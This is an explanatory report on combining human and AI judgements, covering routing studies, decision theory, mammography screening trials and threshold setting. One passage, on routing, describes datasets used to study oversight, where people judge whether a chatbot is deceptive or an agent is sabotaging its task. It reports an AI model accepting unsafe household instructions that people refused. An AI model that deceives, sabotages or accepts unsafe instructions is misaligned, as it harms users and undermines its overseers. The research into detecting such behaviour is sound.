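| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Final decision | Kept answer, right | Kept answer, wrong |
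|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

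The pair's final decision beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in all three studies where the clinicians started out more accurate than the AI, but in none of the four where the AI was more accurate.

This failure seems to come more from clinicians rejecting correct AI advice than from what Campagner and colleagues call a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. By the paper's own counts, clinicians in the four failed studies rarely gave in to bad advice. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they still kept their answer 59% to 84% of the time. The colorectal endoscopists kept only 64% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they kept only 23% of their wrong answers when it was right, and they ended up ahead.

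These seven studies are a small, unsystematic sample. Five used a simulated AI. The spinal study, which had by far the largest gain, used only 12 images.

### The hybrid confirmation tree on real data

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a second person settles each disagreement between the first person and the AI, so nobody has to weigh advice. Berger and colleagues tested this method on six existing datasets by combining recorded human verdicts with an AI's, and compared the result with a majority vote of three people.

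| Dataset | Cases | People | Gain over the three-person vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, magnified images | 100 | 157 | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 points |
| Rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 points |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 points |

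The saving in human judgements was smallest in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and largest for rearrest. The tree also beat majority votes of up to 15 people on all six datasets. These figures use the AI threshold that worked best for the tree, but the gains persisted when Berger and colleagues chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others. Only the skin images had expert judges. Most of the other participants were recruited online.

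For five of the datasets, the tree's failure to beat the AI alone is not very surprising, but in the rearrest data the AI was only slightly better than the people. The tree would have beaten the AI there if the people's errors had been independent of the AI's, but the people and the AI agreed too much for that, slightly more than the people agreed with each other. This AI was a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of past offences, and people reading a short case file probably relied on much the same facts.

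The results are therefore good evidence for replacing one of three human judges with an AI. They don't show that keeping the humans improves accuracy, so an institution that keeps them needs another reason, such as legal responsibility.

### Choosing whose answer to use

Another approach is routing, in which a rule picks either the human's answer or the AI's for each case. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Many of the questions resemble the work of supervising AI systems, such as judging whether a chatbot is being deceptive, whether a software agent is sabotaging its task, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others test factual knowledge, reasoning and knowledge of different cultures.

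The researchers recruited 416 people online. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered each question five times, and again the most common answer counted.

The people were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were right on 49.8%, only the people on 12.7%, only Sonnet on 15.5%, and neither on 22.0%. A perfect router, which always chooses the right answer when either has it, would therefore have reached 78.0%. If their errors had been independent, the people would have been right and Sonnet wrong on 21.7% of questions rather than 12.7%, so shared errors removed about two-fifths of the people's chances to correct Sonnet.

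The people were better partners for Sonnet than Gemini was, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. They corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models' errors.

People working alone corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's errors, while groups who first saw three candidate answers from Sonnet corrected only 20.6%. The researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, so part of the difference may have other causes.

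Shi and colleagues then tried three main routing rules:

- Use whichever side is more confident.
- Use the human answer when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold.
- Predict each side's chance of being right from both confidence scores, and use the side with the better chance.

The rules were fitted on some questions and tested on 3,163 others. On the test questions, Sonnet alone scored 67.0% and unassisted people scored 64.6%. The best rule for combining them scored 68.0%, one point more than Sonnet alone, while a perfect router would have gained 12 points. Nearly all of the gain came from two datasets. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.2% on questions that required searching for facts, and from 72.8% to 74.3% on cultural knowledge.

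The researchers also compared each set-up with the better member on each dataset separately. Across 260 such comparisons, routing did 0.3 points worse on average, even though the researchers picked the best rule for each after seeing the test results.

Confidence was a poor guide to who was right. In one set of household tasks, the people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the people accepted. A good router would have used the human answer here. But on 39 unsafe tasks that the people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule that compared confidence chose Sonnet. With Gemini, the rule based on predicted chances chose the AI on every question, so it missed all 418 cases where the human answer would have corrected the AI's.

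These tasks probably give people more chances to correct the AI than many real tasks would, because the researchers excluded tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or more. But the participants were not specialists, and experts might correct more errors.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier, separate experiment by a team that overlaps with the October paper's. In this experiment, which compared groups of three to five people with GPT-5-mini, the AI started further ahead. The people were right on 49.9% of the test questions and the AI on 68.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952, which could easily be chance.

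Handing people all the questions on which the AI was least confident would have lowered accuracy, because those questions were hard for people too. The AI scored 37.7% on them, and unassisted people scored 28.4%.

### No free lunch

Knowing how good each member is isn't enough to decide whose judgement a routing rule should follow. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved a version of this in *A no free lunch theorem for human-AI collaboration* (2025). According to the summary in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), combining two calibrated predictions can't in general beat both members without information about how their predictions vary together. Exceptions exist only under restrictive conditions.

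Two hypothetical clinics have 100 patients each. In both clinics, a doctor and an AI each give every patient either an 80% or a 40% chance of disease.

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients in each clinic | Diseased, clinic A | Diseased, clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 15 | 10 | 0 |

In both clinics, the doctor and the AI are perfectly calibrated. Of the 75 patients to whom the doctor gives an 80% chance of disease, 60 have it, and of the 25 given a 40% chance, 10 do. The same is true of the AI. If an estimate above 50% counts as positive, the doctor and the AI are each right about 75 of the 100 patients. They disagree equally often in the two clinics.

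The either-positive rule is right about 65 patients in clinic A and 85 in clinic B, while the both-positive rule is right about 85 and 65. Each rule therefore does better than both members in one clinic and worse than both in the other. Nobody can tell from the estimates alone which clinic is which; that requires finding out what happened to the patients. Until then, following the same member every time is the only way to be sure of being right about 75 patients.

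Campagner and colleagues take the theorem to apply to fixed rules that depend only on each member's overall accuracy. A person who looks at the details of a case could still do better if those details help show which member is wrong.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask how much a person needs to know to be sure of gaining. In their model, a forecaster knows how the AI's estimates relate to the forecaster's own, but not exactly how they relate to the truth. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, a small adjustment towards the new information in the AI's estimate always helps. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain exists only when

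γ < δ × (error variance of the human estimate / total variance of the human estimate)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. An expert's estimates contain little error, so the fraction is small, and even a slight overlap between the two sets of errors rules out a guaranteed gain.

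Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions in forecasting and social science, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who take advice from an AI can also count the same evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. Suppose a doctor sees a shadow on a mammogram that is 16 times as common in women with cancer as in women without. If the chance of cancer was 1% beforehand, it is now 14%. An AI then flags the same woman because of the same shadow. The flag adds no new evidence, so the chance should stay at 14%. A doctor who treats the flag as separate evidence of equal strength will multiply the odds by 16 again and arrive at 72%.

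Amin and colleagues model a person who makes only this mistake. The person is estimating an unknown quantity and knows exactly how reliable each source is, but treats the AI's estimate as independent. Let P be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, H that of the person's own evidence, and A that of the AI's. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so more evidence means higher precision.) Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared error of the person with the AI is then:

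1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

The second term is the penalty for overlap. The table applies the model with P = H = 1 and λ = 0.6. The last column shows how well the same person would do if they correctly allowed for the overlap.

| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double counting | Person with AI, no double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
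| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

With the weakest AI, the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of the new evidence, so the person would be better off not seeing the AI's estimate. With the middle one, the pair beats both members despite the double counting, but the strongest AI does better alone than the pair does.

If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, seeing it always helps the person in this model. If more than half overlaps, it helps only when A is greater than (P + H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.4 in this example. The amount of overlap in real pairs is still unclear, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

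### When the AI becomes much more accurate

In the same model, the AI alone does better than the person and AI together once the AI's evidence is about 1.2 times as precise as the person's. With an overlap of only 25%, this happens at about 2.6 times. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always improve on the AI alone, but in the last row of the table the error falls only from 0.400 to 0.397.

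Simple counting leads to a similar conclusion. The next table assumes that people are right 80% of the time and that all errors are independent.

| AI accuracy | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Person's share of correct answers in disagreements | Accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 50% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 8.0% | 18.0% | 31% | 92.8% |
| 95% | 4.0% | 19.0% | 17% | 94.4% |
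| 99% | 0.8% | 19.8% | 4% | 95.7% |

As the AI improves, people have fewer errors to correct, and those errors are harder to find among the disagreements. When the AI is 99% accurate, the person is right in only about one disagreement in 26. Anyone who overrules the AI must pick out that one without overruling the other 25. The tree can't do this, because its second person is wrong a fifth of the time. Even with a perfect AI, the tree would be 96% accurate, because two mistaken people can outvote the AI. Shared errors make these problems worse.

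A much less accurate person can still improve the pair if the AI's remaining errors are of a recognisable kind, as with the unsafe household instructions. Shi and colleagues tried to use such patterns by having a language model read each question and choose between human and AI. They told the model which kinds of question people had done better on in Xu and colleagues' experiment. This method scored about five points higher than the AI alone on questions about deception, but about seven points lower on cultural knowledge. Its average over the eight datasets was about one point lower than the AI's, a difference small enough to be chance.

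## Trials of a human and an AI reading the same mammograms

Screening researchers have tested human and AI pairs on far more cases than any of the experiments above, but most of the tests are simulations. In a simulation, researchers run the AI on mammograms that radiologists read years ago and work out what the decisions would have been under a new procedure. In a prospective study, the AI reads new mammograms, and its reading can lead a programme to recall a woman whom the radiologists would have sent home. The two kinds of study have produced noticeably different results for AI as a second reader.

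### The integration meta-analysis

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, covering about 1.03 million screens, that compared reading with AI to usual reading. Usual reading was done by two radiologists in ten of the studies and by one in the other three.

In six studies, the AI was an independent second reader. In five, it sorted the cases in one of three ways. As a gatekeeper, the AI dismisses the lowest-scoring mammograms and people read the rest. In decision referral, it also sends the highest-scoring women straight to recall, so people read only the mammograms with scores in between. In risk allocation, it dismisses no one and only changes how many people read each case. In the remaining two studies, the AI was an adviser.

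The ratios below compare reading with AI to usual reading, so 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Role of the AI | Studies | Cancers detected | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Sorting | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Adviser | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |
| All | 13 | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) |

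Only the 11% fall in recalls under sorting clearly differs from no effect. The equal detection under sorting is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had mostly chosen thresholds to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity.

The averages also mix live screening with simulation. The next table separates the two, using the one arm that Sossavi and colleagues included from each study. All figures are per 1,000 screens.

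| Study | Role of the AI | Cancers, with AI | Cancers, usual | Recalls, with AI | Recalls, usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prospective** | | | | | |
| Sweden, ScreenTrustCAD | Second reader | 4.70 | 4.50 | 28.0 | 29.3 |
| Sweden, MASAI (interim) | Sorting and advice | 6.10 | 5.07 | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| **Before and after AI arrived** | | | | | |
| Spain | Adviser | 9.00 | 5.83 | 61.0 | 54.0 |
| United States, three sites | Adviser | 7.31 | 5.86 | 116.9 | 118.0 |
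| **Simulation** | | | | | |
| Australia | Second reader | 6.37 | 6.97 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| UK and Hungary | Second reader | 9.72 | 10.12 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Denmark, Southern Region | Second reader | 5.53 | 5.74 | 33.6 | 27.0 |
| Turkey | Second reader | 5.48 | 3.69 | 59.1 | 63.4 |
| Germany, Munich | Second reader, either-positive | 6.43 | 6.43 | 254.5 | 133.6 |
| Sweden, Malmö | Sorting | 8.19 | 8.60 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
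| Denmark, Capital Region | Sorting | 6.81 | 6.91 | 20.6 | 25.3 |
| Germany, eight units | Sorting | 30.27 | 29.44 | 85.3 | 93.2 |
| United States, one centre | Sorting | 6.48 | 6.52 | 64.3 | 71.5 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because the populations and methods differ between rows. The cancer rate for the eight German units is so high because the sample left out many routine screens. In the Munich row, which uses the either-positive rule without arbitration, the pair found the same number of cancers as two radiologists, with nearly twice as many recalls. That recall figure is a maximum, since the researchers did not simulate the consensus meeting that would have dismissed some of the recalls.

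### What a simulation can't find

In the Australian, British-Hungarian and southern Danish simulations, the human and AI pair found slightly fewer cancers than two radiologists. This difference may be mostly due to the method.

In the simulation, the researchers replaced the second radiologist's original verdict with the AI's. When the AI and the first radiologist disagreed, the researchers reused the screening programme's arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise used the second radiologist's verdict. Suppose that both radiologists cleared a woman with an early cancer and the AI flags it. The programme never arbitrated her case, so the simulation uses the second radiologist's verdict and misses the cancer too. The simulated pair therefore can't catch any cancer that both radiologists missed, though it can miss cancers that only the second radiologist caught.

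Sossavi and colleagues cite a later study by the Australian team, which found that reconstructed arbitration of this kind underestimates the effect on both detection and recalls. A long follow-up helps with part of the problem, because some of the overlooked cancers are later found. With 39 months of follow-up, Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would raise detection by 17.7%. The Turkish simulation also showed a large gain, but its researchers picked the AI's threshold after seeing the results.

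Simulations may be more useful for estimating workload, although their results depend on how often the AI and the radiologist disagree. Replacing one of two readers with AI halves the initial human readings, but in the Australian simulation it also quadrupled arbitrations, from about 5% of screens to about 20%. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that a programme that replaces its second reader may just shift the work to arbitration.

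This looks overstated given their own figures. If each arbitration takes one extra reading, the Australian total falls by 41%, from 2.05 readings per woman to 1.20. If three people review each disputed case, it still falls by about a quarter, although a discussion probably takes longer than a routine reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, where the arbitration was real, replacing a radiologist with the AI reduced the number of cases for discussion by 21%.

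The results also depend on which radiologist the AI replaces. RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* describes a simulation of three procedures on more than 249,000 mammograms from southern Denmark. With the AI as first reader, human readings fell by 48.8% and detection held steady. With the AI as second reader, human readings fell by 48.7% and recalls by 2.2%, but sensitivity also fell by 1.5%. In the third procedure, the AI decided the low-risk and high-risk cases and radiologists read the rest. This cut human readings by 49.7% and detected slightly more cancers than usual reading. The Danish researchers say that differences in radiologists' experience influenced these results, so the order might matter less, or have the opposite effect, in another programme.

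Cutting human readings by more than 50% means no human reads some of the mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian simulation on 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. In the simulation, sorting by AI score could have removed about 70% of human readings while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

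### ScreenTrustCAD: replacing one radiologist

ScreenTrustCAD, published in 2023, was an early prospective test of parallel reading. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 Swedish women without seeing one another's results. The AI was an earlier or similar version of the Lunit system that Kwon and colleagues used in Korea. If any of the three flagged a woman, a consensus discussion decided whether to recall her. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what results each combination of readers would have produced. The rates below come from Sossavi and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from those rates.

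| Initial readers | Cancers per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 29.3 | 6.5 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4.70 | 28.0 | 6.0 |
| The AI alone | 4.43 | 15.5 | 3.5 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 4.84 | 31 | 6.4 |

One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The ratio was 1.04 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), so the radiologist and AI together were at least not meaningfully worse than two radiologists. The AI alone was also non-inferior on detection, with about half as many recalls. It worked alone only in the initial reading, and people still decided which of the cases it flagged to recall.

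The table also shows what each reader adds to the others. Adding the AI to two radiologists found 19 more cancers, with roughly five extra recalls for each. Adding the second radiologist to the first radiologist and the AI found only eight more, with roughly 20 extra recalls for each. Adding the first radiologist to the AI alone found 15 more cancers but led to nearly 700 extra recalls, or about 46 for each cancer. On these figures, a programme that already uses the AI finds relatively few more cancers with each human reading, and most of the extra recalls are false alarms.

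This conclusion has two limitations. First, no woman in the study was screened by only one radiologist and the AI. The figures for smaller teams come from a discussion group that served all three readers, and a group with fewer cases or different information might have recalled different women. Second, the counts include only cancers found through screening. They leave out cancers that all three readers missed, so they can be used to compare the combinations but not to work out how many cancers each one missed.

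*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a follow-up by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, looked at the women recalled after the consensus discussion. Cancer was more common among those the AI had flagged than among those a radiologist had flagged. This may be because the AI's flags were better, or because the radiologists in the discussion were more sceptical of them and recalled only the most convincing ones. In the second case, they may also have dismissed some cancers that the AI had found.

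### A third reader in Germany

A programme can also keep both radiologists and add the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement in 15,356 women at one German screening unit between August 2023 and February 2024. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI, a product called Transpara, scored it from 1 to 10. A case went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist found it suspicious or the AI gave it a 10. The radiologists could see the AI's output at the meeting.

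| Initial readers | Cases at consensus meeting | Recalls | Cancers | Share of recalls with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 | 15.2% |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 | 13.7% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 1,848 | 704 | 110 | 15.6% |
| The AI alone | 1,223 | 424 | 102 | 24.1% |

The rows with one radiologist or none were calculated from the same readings, and the figures for one radiologist are averages across the ten who took part.

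The third reader raised detection from 0.68% of women to 0.75%, an increase of ten cancers. Finding these took 861 more consensus discussions, a rise of 61%, and 149 more recalls. The share of discussed cases with cancer fell from 7.5% to 5.1%. Of the additional women recalled, 6.7% had cancer, less than half the usual rate among recalled women.

Fifteen recalls per extra cancer is about three times the figure for the same change in ScreenTrustCAD. The German AI probably had a looser threshold, since its flags led to 28 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 15.5 in Sweden. The products, populations and habits of the consensus groups also differed.

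In the German data, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI looks like the better option. The remaining radiologist and the AI would have found about five more cancers than two radiologists did, with only 15 more recalls but 445 more discussions. The difference in sensitivity was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Of the ten cancers that only the AI found, nine were invasive. All nine were luminal-A-like, a slow-growing type that responds to hormones and has a relatively good outlook. Four of them were lobular cancers, which tend to spread through the breast without forming a clear lump. The AI flagged 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers in the study, while an average radiologist would have caught seven.

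The AI missed 13 cancers that a radiologist found, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues therefore argue that human readers remain essential. The evidence that the AI is worse at finding this type is thin, since there were only 12 triple-negative cancers, of which the AI caught eight and an average radiologist would have caught ten. Still, the extra detections look less valuable than a simple count suggests.

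The paper reports a combined sensitivity of 100% for the three readers because it counts only cancers that the unit found through at least one of them. Of the 115 cancers, the radiologists and the AI both caught 92, the radiologists alone caught 13 and the AI alone caught 10. The paper records no cancers that all three readers missed, but only because nobody had yet followed the women up.

Double reading across the German programme detected about 70% of cancers in 2011 to 2016. If the same was true at this unit, the radiologists found 105 of about 150 cancers, and all three readers missed about 35. If the AI's errors were independent of the radiologists', all three would have missed only one or two. This estimate is rough because the 70% figure is old and may not fit this unit, but the gap between 35 and one or two is so large that the AI and the radiologists almost certainly still share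 errors, many of them probably on cancers that were not visible on the mammograms.

Lehnen and colleagues also describe a version of the third reader that needs fewer radiologists, from a study by Ng and colleagues. When both radiologists had cleared a woman but the AI flagged her, one radiologist reviewed the case instead of a full consensus meeting. Cancer detection rose by 7%.

### MASAI: sorting and advice

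MASAI has the strongest design of the completed studies because it randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. It tested AI sorting and advice, not parallel reading. The AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and radiologists saw the AI's marks on higher-scoring cases. By default, women in the top 1% of risk were recalled unless a radiologist recognised an obvious false alarm. Most women in the AI-supported group had only one human verdict, and when there were two, both radiologists had already seen the AI's output.

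*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, gives interim results for about the first 80,000 women. It reports 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. The recall rate was 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.3%, or from two readings per woman to roughly 1.1.

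Screening found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group. Of the 41 extra cancers, 22 were in situ, which means they had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, and 19 were invasive. Some in situ cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is a mixed benefit. However, Sossavi and colleagues cite a later MASAI analysis in which most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind that screening is meant to find.

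Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These two results are related, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. It can rise because screening finds more cancers or because fewer appear later. The published percentages imply that screening in the AI group found about 29% more cancers. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, that increase would have raised sensitivity to about 78.4%, accounting for more than two-thirds of the gain. The trial does not establish how many of the extra cancers would otherwise have become interval cancers. But it does give good evidence that a programme can drop close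 to half its readings without an obvious loss of safety.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the different parts of the procedure. Detection may have risen because the marks drew attention to small abnormalities, because radiologists looked harder at cases they knew to be high-risk, or because recall was the default at the very top of the scale. Advice alone might account for some of the increase. In PRAIM, a large German study of AI in routine screening, detection was 17.6% higher with AI support and recalls were unchanged, while the median reading time fell from 67 seconds to 39. The Spanish and American clinics in the second table above also found more cancers after they introduced AI marks, but these were before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the clinics or their patients could explain the increase.

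### EDITH: both designs in one trial

None of these studies randomly assigned women to parallel reading, but EDITH, a British trial that began recruiting in November 2026, will. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and include nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Citizen's article of the same title (2026) reports 30 sites. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a target of 660,000 women and a planned start in May 2026.

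The researchers will randomise clinic days, so all the women who attend a centre on the same day get the same kind of reading. Each centre will use all three:

- In the control arm, two people read each mammogram, as now.
- In the second-reader arm, one person reads the mammogram first, and the AI then looks for cancers that person may have missed.
- In the sorting arm, the AI goes first. One person reads the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, all knowing the AI's result. Cases with a very high score always go to arbitration.

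At least one person reads every mammogram in all three arms, and human arbitrators settle disagreements. Women can opt out. If the AI can't process a woman's mammogram, for example because she has a breast implant, two people read it, but the analysis still counts her in her assigned arm. The results are therefore a fair test of what would happen if a whole service adopted the procedure.

EDITH has two main outcomes, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will compare each AI arm with the control arm, but the registry entry lists no direct comparison of the two AI arms. The researchers regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure taken from MASAI. That was an increase of about 20% in MASAI, but it would be 11% at the current English rate of 9.0 per 1,000.

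With about 220,000 women in each arm, chance could shift the difference in detection by about 0.6 per 1,000 in either direction, or somewhat more because women screened at the same clinic on the same day may be similar. The trial is easily large enough to distinguish a gain of one per 1,000 from no gain. But the registered hypothesis is that the gain is *at least* one per 1,000, which, taken literally, would require an observed gain of about 1.6 per 1,000.

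An AI arm passes on recalls if it adds no more than two per 1,000 women. The German unit's third reader added almost ten, so it would have failed by a wide margin. Replacing one German radiologist with AI would have added about one, and the same change in ScreenTrustCAD slightly reduced recalls. The second-reader arm therefore has a reasonable chance of passing, depending on where each centre sets its AI's threshold.

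That threshold may vary, because the centres will not all use the same product. According to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*, EDITH will test five AI systems. The researchers will allocate one to each centre at random, so the main results will be an average over several products. Towards the end of the trial, they will run all five systems on its stored mammograms to compare the systems' accuracy by type of mammography machine and by women's age, ethnicity and breast density.

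The main analysis will show whether AI finds more cancers, but not whether fewer women develop cancer after a clear result. These interval cancers take years to appear, and the researchers won't have counted them by then. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, and the final analysis needs either a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up, so it can't be completed before the end of 2031.

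The Royal College of Radiologists supports the trial but doesn't expect it to solve the shortage of radiologists soon. In *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*, Katharine Halliday, then the College's president, warned that AI "carries major risks" and needs expert clinical oversight. She also said that a rigorous study would take time, while the College projected a 40% shortfall in consultant radiologists by 2028. When recruitment was about to begin, the College said in *Real potential but not a quick fix* that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

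## Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

EDITH's results will depend on where each centre sets its AI's threshold, and the same was true of earlier studies. Sossavi and colleagues found that all but one of the studies they pooled used either the vendor's default threshold or one that researchers had fixed on separate data. A centre can use such a threshold without deciding how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one cancer, but every threshold implies some such number.

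### The rule for a single reader

Suppose a woman has probability p of having cancer. Let C_FN be the cost of missing a cancer, compared with finding it, and C_FP the cost of recalling a healthy woman, compared with leaving her alone. "Cost" here means any kind of harm, including anxiety and lost years of life. Sending her home has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and recalling her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Recall is the better choice when the first is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to:

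p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so it is easier to work with R = C_FN / C_FP, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If R is 40, the threshold is 1/41, or 2.4%.

The ratio depends partly on how much an early diagnosis helps. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients a stroke or a serious bleed. If these harms are as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

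People can reasonably disagree about how much worse one error is than the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual threshold is 10%, which means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer. Discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A threshold of 5% implies that a missed cancer is as bad as 19 unnecessary operations, while 40% implies that it is as bad as one and a half.

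The rule also picks out a point on the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile until the slope of the curve falls to:

[(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × (C_FP / C_FN)

At 1% prevalence with R = 40, the slope is 99/40, or about 2.5. All points on a line with this slope have the same expected cost, and the best threshold is where the highest such line touches the curve. *Automated Assessment of Cardiovascular Sufficiency Using Non-Invasive Physiological Data* uses this method to set an alarm for patients being resuscitated.

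With real data, we can count the extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. In Hovda and colleagues' Norwegian data, flagging the top 2% instead of the top 1% added 11 false alarms per extra cancer. Going from 2% to 3% added 24, and going from 3% to 10% added 69. If these four thresholds were the only options, a programme with R = 20 should flag the top 2%, one with R = 40 the top 3%, and one with R = 100 the top 10%.

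### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned this reasoning into a way to compare tests. They subtract false alarms from true positives after converting them at the chosen rate:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold probability, which equals 1/R. At a threshold of 10%, w is 1/9.

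Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the benign ones. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The model spared 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery, which counts as much as detecting 33 cancers when one cancer is weighted the same as nine unnecessary operations. The difference in net benefit is small because the model also missed 20 cancers.

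A decision curve plots the result of this calculation over a range of thresholds, alongside the results for treating everyone and treating no one. The best strategy at each threshold is the one with the highest curve, so people who disagree about R can still agree on a strategy if its curve is highest across the whole range they consider reasonable.

The table does this at three values of R for the running example of 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, assuming independent errors. Net benefit is in cancers per 10,000 women.

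| | R = 20 (threshold 4.8%) | R = 40 (2.4%) | R = 100 (1.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-positive | 66.0 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| Human alone | 55.3 | 67.6 | 75.1 |
| AI alone | 45.4 | 65.2 | 77.1 |
| Either-positive | 34.6 | 65.8 | 84.5 |

The four strategies are almost equal at R = 40, but the choice among them matters a great deal at R = 20 or R = 100.

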